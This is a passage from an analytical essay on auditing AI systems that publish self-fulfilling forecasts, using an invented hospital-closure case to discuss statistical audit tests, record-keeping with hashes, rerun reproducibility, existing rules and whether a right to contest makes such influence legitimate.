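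A forecaster might refuse to give an auditor access to something important, such as the list of lenders that bought a forecast. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should assume the worst if a company has no good reason for refusing. This rule is sensible here, provided the forecaster can first offer a safer arrangement, such as letting the auditor read the list on the premises without copying it.

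### Audit laws that don't reach forecasts

Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits apply to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that auditors will check compliance with the law, which deals mainly with catastrophic risks, and that the companies must publish redacted summaries of the results.

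This law would not help the hypothetical hospital. A start-up that sells closure forecasts is too small for the law to cover, and an audit of the company behind its language model wouldn't examine the model's output about hospitals. An amendment also clarifies that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

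TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection would be weaker for an audit of forecasts, because statistical tests can settle some of the questions.

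New York City's rules are closer to what the hospital needs. Casper and colleagues mention that the city requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Those audits check for discrimination, though, and a forecaster that doesn't discriminate can still make forecasts that cause hospitals to close.

### Testing calibration

The simplest test checks whether events happen as often as the forecaster says. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true rate. The number of forecasts that the auditor needs is about

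$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the auditor an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. If the forecaster says 80% and the true rate is 70%, the auditor needs 137 forecasts. If the true rate is 75%, the auditor needs 528, because halving the error roughly quadruples the number needed.

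The auditor needs 137 forecasts that are all close to 80%. If only one in 20 is, it needs more than 2,700 forecasts to find them. With two-year forecasts, it also has to wait two years for the outcomes.

The formula assumes independent outcomes, but hospitals in the same state depend on the same budget and may fail together. If the forecasts come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten hospitals per state and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample size rises from 137 to about 260.

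An auditor that tests many groups, such as small hospitals and rural hospitals, will also find false patterns. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor should therefore announce its main tests in advance and treat anything else it finds as a reason to collect new data.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a performative forecaster does no harm, because a forecast can be calibrated and still cause closures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. When a model fits data that its own predictions helped to produce, nothing in the data indicates that another model might have done better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an auditor can check whether a model fits its own results by examining only that model, but to show that no other model would have done better, the auditor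 would need to know what each alternative would have caused.

### Testing the effect of publication

To measure what publishing does, the auditor has to compare published forecasts with similar ones that nobody published. The best way is to let chance decide. The forecaster prepares a forecast for every hospital, publishes a random half and locks the rest away. If p₁ is the closure rate without publication, p₂ the rate with it and p̄ their average, each group needs about

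$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

To detect a rise in closures from 20% to 30%, the auditor needs 294 hospitals in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it needs about 1,100. If every hospital reacted like the invented one, whose chance of closure rises from 10% to 95%, five in each group would be enough.

The auditor can also compare the withheld forecasts with outcomes to see how good the forecaster's pre-publication estimates are, since nobody has reacted to those forecasts.

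An average can still hide opposing effects. Publication might prompt a rescue in rich towns and frighten lenders in poor ones, leaving the overall closure rate unchanged. Lenders can also spread the effect from hospitals with published forecasts to those without. A bank that loses money on a hospital with a published forecast may cut its lending to one whose forecast is still secret, which makes publication look less harmful than it is. The auditor could reduce this problem by randomising whole regions, but would then need more hospitals.

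### The ethics of withholding forecasts at random

In an experiment with 294 hospitals in each group, publishing forecasts causes about 29 extra closures if it raises the closure rate from 20% to 30%. If the forecaster would otherwise have published nothing, the experiment causes these closures, but if it would have published every forecast, the experiment prevents about as many by withholding some. Withholding some of an established service's forecasts is therefore much easier to justify than publishing forecasts that would have stayed private.

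Withholding a forecast can hurt people too. A nurse might have found another job in time if she had seen the forecast. The usual defence of randomised trials in medicine is that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, and that defence applies here if the effect of publication is uncertain. It wouldn't apply to a forecast that an emergency department will close next week, because patients need to know where to go. The auditor should exclude such forecasts from the experiment and stop it early if one group is clearly doing worse.

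Consent is a harder problem because the hospital can't consent for its nurses, and nobody can ask the nurses about a particular forecast without revealing that it exists. The forecaster could announce publicly that it withholds a random half of its forecasts, and an outside ethics committee could approve the plan. The announcement would also stop lenders from treating a missing forecast as a bad sign.

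Some experiments withhold less. The forecaster could publish every forecast but choose the date at random within a three-month period. This would show whether lenders leave soon after publication, but not the effect on closures over two years. The forecaster could also publish a single figure for some hospitals and a conditional forecast for others. Everyone would get a warning, and the auditor would learn which kind of forecast does less harm.

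Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised American trial in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools introduced an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but suspensions and low average grades hadn't changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that the trial suggested a fall in course failures. Because the system was new to these schools, the trial didn't take warnings away from anyone who already relied on them.

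### What Wisconsin's cut-off revealed

Wisconsin's risk labels created something close to an experiment, although nobody withheld scores at random. A student got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three percentage points, was below 78.5%. A student with a predicted chance of 75.4% was therefore labeled high risk, while one with 75.6% was labeled moderate risk. Students just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise very similar, so a difference between the two groups' graduation rates would suggest that the label itself had an effect. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

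Perdomo and colleagues looked at students within one percentage point of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

| Change of label | Students | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
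| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The high-risk label may have helped students considerably, since 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the result is also compatible with no effect or slight harm. The researchers would have needed about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. This was the first large-scale study of such a system's long-term effects, and it used nearly a decade of data from a whole state, so an auditor with two years of hospital forecasts should expect to be even less certain.

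The auditor also needs to know what people did with the forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin never systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores. So if the label really had no effect, it is hard to tell whether that was because schools gave high-risk students the wrong help or because they gave them none. With hospitals, the auditor would want to know which lenders read the forecast and what they did next.

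Graduation rates don't capture every effect of a label either. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who attended Milwaukee's public schools and thinks they probably considered her "high risk": "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." An auditor who hadn't interviewed students might not have thought to measure this.

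Perdomo and colleagues also found that Wisconsin could have identified students to help just as effectively without individual scores, using only information about schools and districts, largely because the state is so segregated. Five schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. An auditor of hospital forecasts might similarly find that state funding explains most closures. The forecaster could then warn about a whole region, which might give politicians the same information without showing lenders which hospital to withdraw from first.

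The same method could work for hospitals if lenders react at 50%, but a good appeals procedure would interfere with it. Hospitals with strong evidence would have their forecasts cut from 52% to 48%, so those just below 50% would be healthier than those just above it. The auditor should therefore sort hospitals by their first published figure, before any appeal.

### Testing whom the forecaster favours

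An auditor should also look at cases where more than one forecast would have come true if published, as with 10% and 95% for the invented hospital. A single choice between such forecasts proves little, but a series of choices may show that the forecaster favours somebody.

Suppose the auditor finds 40 such cases. In 20 of them, the hospital's owner also buys forecasts from the company, which published the gloomier figure in only four. In the other 20, the company published it in 14. If the choice of figure were unrelated to whether the owner was a customer, a gap that large would arise in fewer than one in 200 audits.

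Comparing groups matters because a high or low share of gloomy forecasts may only reflect the forecaster's policy. The auditor should ask for that policy in advance and check that the forecaster applies it to everyone. A gap between groups might also have an innocent explanation, such as the forecaster's customers being in better financial shape than other hospitals, so the auditor should compare hospitals with similar finances.

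The forecaster may be favouring its own accuracy record rather than a customer. For the invented hospital, the gloomier figure gets the better expected Brier score. For another hospital, the self-consistent forecasts might be 5% and 70%, and the lower figure would score better. A forecaster that publishes 95% for the first hospital and 5% for the second may be choosing the figures that score best, whereas one that publishes 95% and 70% has some other reason to prefer gloomy figures.

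This test is the least reliable of the three. The auditor never sees what would have happened after the other forecast, so it has to estimate how lenders would have reacted. If it relies on the forecaster's model of the lenders, bias in that model could completely hide the choice. Withholding some forecasts at random would help, because the auditor could then see what lenders do without a figure.

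### When there is only one forecast

None of these tests works for a forecast about a unique event, such as whether a country will leave a currency union. A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether a forecast of 80% was right. The forecaster can't both publish the forecast and withhold it, so the auditor can't compare the results, and one choice between two figures isn't enough to establish a pattern. Forecasts about a town's only hospital pose a similar problem unless the auditor can find enough comparable hospitals.

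The auditor can still ask rival forecasters for their own estimates. The rivals should see the evidence that was available before publication, but not the published figure. If three of them put the invented hospital's chance of closure at 12%, 15% and 20%, and the audited forecaster's own estimate before publication was 55%, it should explain the difference. It may still be right, especially if its rivals all use the same language model and so may make the same mistakes.

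Accidents sometimes provide a small experiment. Suppose an email fault delayed the forecast by a month for three of the hospital's six lenders. During that month, the three that had received it withdrew and the other three stayed. If the forecast had no effect and three lenders were going to leave anyway, there is a one in 20 chance that they would be exactly the three that had received it. That is useful evidence, but lenders also copy each other, so the difference could easily disappear before anyone measured it.

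The auditor can also review the process by checking whether the forecaster followed its own rules, looked for evidence on both sides and considered how lenders would react. It can run the original version of the system 200 times on the original evidence. If the results average 45% and the forecaster published 60%, somebody may have changed the figure, or the company may have run the system several times and picked the answer it preferred. The auditor can find such misconduct in a single case without waiting to see whether the hospital closes, but it can't establish from this review that 60% was right, because even a perfect process can produce a bad forecast.

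## The records an AI forecaster must keep

An auditor can run the original version of a forecasting system on the original evidence only if the forecaster has kept both. Appeals also depend on records, since a hospital can't dispute a factor that nobody wrote down. Each forecast therefore needs a forecast record, a file from which a reviewer can reconstruct how the forecaster made the forecast and why it published it. It makes more sense to choose what to keep based on the questions a reviewer will ask than to store everything, because a panel with two weeks to decide has to be able to find things.

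### What a reviewer will ask

An AI forecaster must first record the exact wording of the question, the deadline and a resolution rule that names the source that will settle the answer. Otherwise, it can later choose whichever definition makes its forecast correct. "The hospital will close", for example, could mean that it locks its doors, stops admitting inpatients or merges with a larger hospital. The Sheps Center counts a rural hospital as closed once it stops providing general inpatient care, even if the building stays open as a clinic. The record must also show when the forecaster stopped searching for evidence, when it finished the estimate and when it published the forecast. If a forecast leaves out a loan renewal that happened on Tuesday, the forecaster missed it if it finished on Wednesday, but not if it finished on Monday.

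The reviewer also has to identify the system. A product name like "ChatGPT" isn't precise enough, because the company can change the model behind it. The record should give the dated version of the model, its settings, the full instructions, the search tools and the version of the software around it. If an employee changed or approved the result, the record should name them.

The forecaster should save a timestamped copy of each page when it reads it, rather than a link, because web pages change and disappear. It should also save its search queries and any results it saw but didn't open. These records help reviewers assess complaints that the forecaster missed evidence. When Cao and colleagues looked for factors that AuditForecast had missed, they counted only those for which information was already available when the system ran. Without timestamped copies, a reviewer couldn't separate evidence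 the forecaster overlooked from news that came later.

To retrace the steps from evidence to figure, the reviewer needs the base probability and its comparison group, the factors with their multipliers, and the calculation that combines them. A general description of the method would leave too much out. For example, AuditForecast used the same kind of statistical model in 91.8% of its forecasts about share-price ranges, but took the model's volatility figure sometimes from option prices, sometimes from past price movements and sometimes from a mixture. The record should also contain every run of the system, not only the one whose figure the forecaster preferred.

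A performative forecast needs a fuller record than an ordinary one because the reviewer also has to know what the forecaster expected publication to do. The record must include the estimate before publication, the reactions the forecaster predicted, every self-consistent forecast it found, and its reason for publishing one of them instead of another or a conditional forecast. The forecaster should store its estimate before it considers the effect of publishing. Otherwise it could settle on 95% and then record whatever estimate makes 95% look natural.

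An auditor who wants to compare lenders that heard a forecast early with lenders that heard it late needs to know who received it and exactly when. To test whether the forecaster favoured its customers, the auditor also needs a list of who paid. When a figure changes, the forecaster should add a dated entry with the new figure, the reason for it and the people it told, and never overwrite the old one. A nurse who relied on the old figure can then still prove what it was.

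### Proving that nobody altered the record

A forecaster that overlooked a renewed loan has a motive to add it to its file afterwards. To show that the file hasn't changed, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash with the forecast. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters for a file of any length. Anyone with the file can quickly repeat the calculation, and changing even one comma produces a completely different hash. A reviewer who receives the record a year later can therefore recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

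To cheat, the forecaster would need to prepare two different records with the same hash, so that it could produce either one. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, attempts. Computers making a billion trillion attempts a second would need about 11 billion years. Some older formulas are weaker. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, which many programs still used.

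Someone other than the forecaster has to vouch for the date, since a forecaster can backdate a page on its own website. The forecaster could send the hash to a time-stamping service, lodge it with a regulator or print it in a newspaper. The American company Surety began publishing hashes in the notices of The New York Times in the 1990s. A hash dated in any of these ways proves that the record existed by that date, but the record may be older. If it matters when the record was completed, the forecaster can include in it something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's share prices.

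A hash doesn't normally reveal what is in the file, so the forecaster can commit itself to a figure before publishing it. But the contents of a very short file can be guessed. If the file contained only a whole-number percentage, a lender could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The forecaster can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until it discloses the record.

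However, a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The file may have been false from the beginning. The forecaster could also hash one record with a forecast of 10% and another with 95%, and later produce only the one that suits it. A chain makes this harder. If *r*ᵢ is the forecaster's *i*th record and *H* is the hash formula, the forecaster publishes

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Each hash depends on all the earlier records, so if the forecaster deletes or edits record 40, the recalculated hashes from 40 onwards will no longer match the published ones. A reviewer can demand to see every record in the chain, including any that would embarrass the forecaster.

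Even a chain can't prove that the record is complete, because the forecaster may have left a forecast out of it. The reviewer has to look for evidence that the forecaster doesn't control. If the forecaster is a start-up that rents a language model and pays by usage, the best evidence may be the provider's billing records. If the provider's usage log lists 60 runs about the hospital and the record contains 20, the forecaster has to explain the other 40.

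### Running the forecast again

Even with a perfect record, a reviewer who reruns a forecast will often get a different answer. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many programs can be set to always pick the most likely one, but some providers don't offer this setting for their reasoning models.

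Answers can vary even with that setting, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰. A tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and everything after that word may then change. An AI forecaster might then run a different search and read different evidence.

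In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of this problem to how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The company gave an open model the same request 1,000 times, taking the most likely word each time, and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the calculations so that the other requests no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, and one test that had taken 26 seconds took 42. By the end of 2025, SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running open models, offered similar settings.

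This solution works for forecasters that run a model on their own servers. Those that rent one depend on the provider, which may retire the model long before anyone knows whether the hospital has closed. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would make later reruns possible in principle, but Anthropic didn't promise to keep the old models available to customers.

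Exact reproduction is often unnecessary. The American reproducibility standard for influential information allows "an acceptable degree of imprecision or error", and ACUS explains that this degree depends on the impact the information may have. For machine-learning results, Vought told agencies to disclose at least the specific methods, design parameters, algorithms and assumptions. He also told them to release any specialised computer code where the law allows it.

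Applied to a language model, this standard lets a reviewer compare averages. Suppose the results of single runs have a standard deviation of *s* percentage points. The forecaster averaged *m* runs and the reviewer averages *n* new ones. If nothing about the system has changed, then about 95% of the time the two averages will differ by less than

$$d = 1.96\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 8 points and 20 runs on each side, *d* is 5.0 points. If the reviewer makes 200 runs instead of 20, *d* falls to 3.7 points. But if the forecaster used only one run, *d* is still 15.7 points even with 200 new runs, and a reviewer could rarely show that something had gone wrong. A forecaster that lenders rely on should therefore average several runs and keep a record of each one.

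Comparing averages is enough when the dispute is about whether the system normally gives roughly this figure on this evidence, provided the margin of error is small enough for the decision at stake. With a margin of 5 points, an estimate of 60% stays above the invented lenders' threshold of 50%, but an estimate of 52% might not, so in that case the reviewer should insist on more runs. Reruns can't establish what happened on the day, such as whether the system read a false report or an employee changed the figure, so the reviewer needs the stored output for that. Reproducing the output exactly helps the reviewer check that it came from the stated model, but doesn't show that the answer is right, because the system may be repeating the same mistake.

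If nobody can run the old model, a forecaster could give the stored evidence to several other models whose training ended before the outcome was known, and report how far their estimates differ. This is similar to what the American rules require when privacy or trade secrets prevent full disclosure. The agency must then carry out and document especially rigorous robustness checks. It must disclose its data sources, methods and assumptions in every case.

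### What existing rules require

The EU AI Act, American rules for credit-rating agencies and a checklist for epidemic researchers each cover part of what a reviewer needs.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring systems once they are on the market, and helping organisations monitor the operation of the systems they use. Settling disputes over individual results is not one of these purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific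 guidance on what data to record.

Articles 19 and 26, which start on the same dates, require suppliers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide to compliance software, gives the period as ten years, but it seems to confuse the logs with the technical documentation that suppliers must keep under Article 18. Under the six-month minimum, a company could lawfully delete the logs of a two-year forecast 18 months before anyone knew the outcome. A forecast about a hospital is unlikely to count as high-risk in any case, since the Act's rules on credit scoring cover only people.

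Rating agencies have more detailed duties under Rule 17g-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (*Application for registration as a nationally recognized statistical rating organization*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). An agency must record which analysts worked on a rating, who approved it, who paid for it and who subscribes. It must also keep the work papers behind the rating, emails about it and written complaints about the analysts' performance. But the rule doesn't cover drafts, and agencies must show the records only to the SEC, not to the companies they rate.

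*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a voluntary checklist called EPIFORGE. A panel of 46 people scored possible items from 1 to 10 over three rounds of emails. Items that averaged at least 8 were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and the rest were discussed at a final meeting. The final 19 items include the source of the data, the model's assumptions and code, how far ahead it forecasts, and a comparison with a simpler model.

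| What a reviewer needs | AI Act logs | SEC Rule 17g-2 | EPIFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and date | Not specified | Each rating action and its date | Target, time horizon and a time-stamped version |
| System | Not specified | Procedures, analysts and approvers | Model description and code |
| Evidence | Not specified | Work papers, including private information | Source data, or a reason for withholding it |
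| Steps | Not specified | Work papers, but not drafts | Methods, assumptions and uncertainty |
| Expected effect of publication | No | No | Only in part |
| Recipients and payers | No | Yes | No |
| Later revisions | Not specified | Full rating history | New version numbers |
| Minimum storage time | Six months | Three years | None |

None of the three requires a forecaster to estimate how publishing a forecast will affect the outcome. EPIFORGE comes closest, telling researchers to state any assumptions about current and future interventions and to discuss what a forecast might mean for public health decisions. But researchers could do both without asking whether their forecast will frighten people into staying at home, which would make the forecast wrong.

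The SEC rule includes a useful precedent for filling this gap. An agency that relies heavily on a quantitative model to rate an asset-backed security (an investment that pays out from a pool of loans) must record the reason for any material difference between its final rating and the one the model implies. This requirement covers only ratings of this kind. A similar rule for performative forecasts would require a reason whenever the published figure differs from the estimate before publication.

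### The hospital's record

Suppose the forecaster publishes a 95% chance of closure when its evidence supports only 60%. The hospital would suspect it of exaggerating. The invented example below shows what a complete record might contain.

| Reviewer's question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What did it forecast? | Will the hospital stop admitting inpatients before 4 March 2028? The state's register of licensed hospitals settles the answer. |
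| When? | Evidence search ended 2 March 2026, 14:00. Estimate stored 15:10. List of facts sent to the hospital 16:00. Forecast published 4 March, 09:00. |
| By what system? | Program version 3.2 with a rented language model. Dated model version, settings, instructions and search tool attached. The head of research approved the forecast without changing it. |
| From what evidence? | 118 saved documents with retrieval times. Newest accounts: 31 December 2025. Reason for staff departures: not found. |
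| By what steps? | 28 of 140 comparable hospitals closed, so the base probability is 20%. Typical run: odds of 0.25 × 3 (debts) × 2 (staff departures) = 1.5. Twenty runs, all attached, averaging 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points. |
| What would publication do? | Chance of closure if lenders renew: 10%. If they withdraw: 95%. Lenders expected to withdraw if the figure is 50% or more, judging by their response to 14 earlier forecasts. Self-consistent forecasts: 10% and 95%. |
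| Why 95%? | Company policy is to publish the self-consistent forecast closest to the estimate before publication. Conditional forecast rejected because customers prefer a single figure. |
| Who received it, and who paid? | Two of the six lenders, which subscribe, at 08:00 on 4 March. Everyone else at 09:00. The hospital paid nothing. |
| What changed later? | 6 March: the hospital proved that most of the departing nurses had retired. Original estimate corrected to 43%. Separate statement on the current risk sent to all recipients. |

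The record partly clears the forecaster. Its estimate of 60% wasn't self-consistent, so it would have been wrong as soon as the lenders read it. The figures also reveal how likely the forecaster thought the lenders were to leave without a forecast. If *w* is that chance, then

$$0.95w + 0.10(1 - w) = 0.60$$

which makes *w* about 59%. The forecaster therefore knew that publishing 95% would turn a 59% chance of withdrawal into near-certainty and add 35 percentage points to the chance of closure. In the notation of its own calculation, publication multiplied the odds by 12.7, far more than the debts and the departures together.

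The company's policy makes the error about the nurses much more serious. Under the policy, the forecaster publishes 95% if its estimate is above 52.5%, the midpoint between 10% and 95%, and 10% if its estimate is below that. Correcting the error lowers the estimate from 60% to 43%, so the forecaster should have published 10% instead of 95%. If the record had omitted the policy, the forecaster could have accepted the correction and still insisted that 95% was self-consistent.

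A reviewer could also challenge the policy itself. With the surgeon's resignation added, the corrected estimate would be 53% and the policy would select 95% again. It is hard to justify letting a difference of half a point decide whether the lenders stay. The reason for rejecting a conditional forecast is also weak, because customers' preference for a single figure doesn't help the nurses. The prediction about the lenders rests on their response to only 14 earlier forecasts, so letters from two or three lenders promising to renew could outweigh it. The subscribers' extra hour would also need an explanation, because the first lenders to leave have the best chance of getting their money back.

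### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A complete record includes material the forecaster can't show everyone, such as a nurse's name, a lender's confidential remark or the company's instructions to its model. Vought recommends tiered access, with less detailed data for the public and more for authorised researchers. A forecaster could publish the question, the list of factors and the expected effect of publication. The hospital could also see the evidence about itself, and the auditor could see everything, including the list of customers. Copyright is another reason for the forecaster to let reviewers inspect its saved news articles rather than republish them.

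Deleting personal data, even one name, changes the hash of the whole file, so a reviewer can no longer use that hash to check the rest. The forecaster can avoid this by hashing each item separately, with its own random string, and then hashing the list of hashes. If it later has to delete a nurse's name, it keeps the hash of the deleted item, and the reviewer can still check that nothing else has changed.

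Storing the records is cheap. In one comparison by Cao and colleagues, AuditForecast averaged about 12 web searches per question. If each search saved ten two-megabyte pages, 20 runs would take up less than five gigabytes. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, it would cost about $6 to keep them for five years, which covers the two years of the forecast and three more for an audit. The 20 runs themselves would cost more, perhaps $60 at a few dollars each.

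Employees' time is the larger expense. The SEC's *Rule 17g-2 Records to be made and retained* (2014) appears to estimate that the rule requires 2,457 hours of work a year in total. Ten rating agencies were registered at the time, so each would spend about 250 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. A start-up that publishes thousands of forecasts couldn't write a careful assessment of lenders' reactions to each one. But it could automatically log the question, system, evidence and steps for every forecast, and assess the effect of publication only for those that lenders or similar bodies are likely to use.

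A small forecaster could also go bankrupt and shut down its servers before 2028, making its records unavailable. The SEC lets an outside custodian hold a rating agency's records if the custodian promises in writing to hand them over when the SEC asks. A similar arrangement would protect the hospital if the forecaster failed, and would stop a forecaster from quietly discarding a file that makes it look bad.

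### Records written for the reviewer

People who expect a reviewer to read their records may write them to look good, and a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Automatic logs are harder to embellish than written explanations, so the forecaster should rely on them where it can and save each stage of its work before starting the next. A reviewer can then check, for instance, whether the forecaster made the 60% estimate before anyone discussed the lenders.

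Employees can also discuss important matters where no record is kept. In September 2024 six rating agencies agreed to pay the SEC more than $49 million in total because they had failed to keep employees' work-related messages. A forecaster could require its staff to discuss forecasts only on recorded channels, but it can't record a conversation in a corridor. If it had to keep every rough draft, its staff might also stop writing down doubts that would have improved the forecast. A reasonable compromise is to keep every run of the system and every change to a figure, but not every note staff make while thinking.

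The expected effect of publication is the hardest entry to get an honest answer for, because writing it down may harm the forecaster. A company that records "lenders will read this and leave" has created evidence for anyone who sues it. A rival that never considers the effect has nothing to disclose and can claim that it didn't know. A duty to record only what the forecaster happened to consider would therefore reward ignorance. For forecasts sold to lenders, a blank entry should be grounds for sending the forecast back. The forecaster could still answer "unknown", provided that it says what it tried to find out and gives the range of effects it thinks possible.

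## Whether the chance to challenge makes a forecaster's influence legitimate

The invented forecaster published 95% even though it expected the figure to drive the hospital's lenders away. Suppose it also gives notice, lists its factors, answers to an independent panel and submits to a yearly audit. It might then claim a right to its influence over the town, because anyone who objects can challenge it. The argument behind that claim has three premises:

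1. A forecaster that knowingly selects among possible futures exercises power over the people who will live in them.
2. Such power is legitimate if the forecaster can justify it to those people, and illegitimate if it can't.
3. The chance to dispute a forecast before an independent reviewer supplies that justification.

If all three are true, a forecaster that people can challenge is legitimate.

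### Why contestation might justify power

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a moral reason to think that contestation justifies power. In his view, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. A government could not function if every decision needed everyone's consent, so Pettit relies on contestation instead. Power stops being arbitrary when those under it can challenge it effectively and make its holder take their interests into account. On this view, a forecaster that could close the hospital would dominate the town even if it kindly published 10%, but it might not if it had to answer to a panel.

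The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 for a right to contest AI decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their view that such a right would help correct errors and injustices and make both AI systems and their results more legitimate. They also distinguish stronger versions of the right from weaker ones. A law can set out notice and deadlines in advance or merely establish that people may contest a decision, and it can specify grounds for a challenge or only a process. A forecaster that promises to "consider all complaints" therefore offers a much weaker right than one that must answer within two days and correct any proven error.

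The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept the authority of bodies such as courts and the police. He found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say, and when the authority is neutral, treats them with respect and explains itself. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on this finding to recommend giving people a "credible second look" at AI decisions, with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective remedies.

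But Tyler and Abiri use "legitimate" differently from Pettit. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power use their power rightfully, whereas Pettit asks whether they really do. The argument works only if "legitimate" has Pettit's meaning throughout. If its last premise rests on Tyler's evidence, the argument shows only that people will probably accept a forecaster with an appeals panel.

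### Foreseeing an effect and choosing it

The forecaster could reply that it aimed only at accuracy, and that the hospital's closure was a side effect it foresaw but didn't choose. Philosophers draw this distinction in the doctrine of double effect. For example, the doctrine allows a doctor to give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it might shorten the patient's life, because the death isn't what relieves the pain.

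This is a good defence if the lenders were leaving anyway, because 95% would then have been accurate even if nobody had read it. But the forecaster's evidence supported only 60%. The 95% became accurate because lenders read it and left, so the forecast came true through the harm it caused. A forecast of 10% would also have come true if published, so a wish to be accurate can't explain why the forecaster chose 95%.

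The fact that the lenders also made a choice doesn't mean the forecaster had no power. The defence is stronger for a forecaster with only one self-consistent figure, which could decide whether to publish but had no choice between accurate figures. It is strongest for a forecaster that had no reason to expect any reaction.

### Who is owed a justification

People often harm others without owing them a justification. A baker who opens a better shop may put the old one out of business, and a critic can drive customers away from a restaurant. But a bad review doesn't make the food worse, and diners can taste it and find out if the critic was wrong. If a forecast leads a hospital to close, nobody can check whether it would have survived without the forecast. The nurses and patients also can't punish a bad forecaster by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never the forecaster's customers.

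Abiri makes a similar point about search engines and social media, where private companies decide what the public can easily see. He cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that those who run such systems owe people enough explanation to judge whether the power over them is legitimate. It seems reasonable for this duty to grow with a forecaster's influence, so a blogger with 40 readers would owe the hospital very little explanation.

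It is harder to see how a forecaster could justify itself to all of the people affected when they want different things. The hospital wants a figure that keeps its lenders, a nurse wants an early warning, and a lender wants its money back. The best answer is that the forecaster has to justify the rule it follows, even though the rule won't give everyone the result they want. A nurse and a lender could both accept a rule of publishing conditional forecasts, since both would learn something useful, but neither has much reason to accept one of publishing whichever figure gets the best Brier score.

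### Approval after the event

The town's residents could object that they never consented to the forecaster's influence. Nobody asked them whether they wanted closure forecasts, or which figure the company should publish when either of two would come true if published. A panel that meets two weeks later can correct an error, but it can't give permission on the residents' behalf, just as a good complaints procedure doesn't amount to consent from a patient whose surgeon operated without asking.

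Abiri raises this problem about Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such procedures can make a company's use of its power legitimate, but they can't justify its having that power. Pettit's theory doesn't solve the problem either, because he pairs contestation with elections. He compares citizens to authors when they vote and to editors when they contest decisions. An appeals panel lets the town contest the forecaster's choices, but the company still makes those choices without the town's vote.

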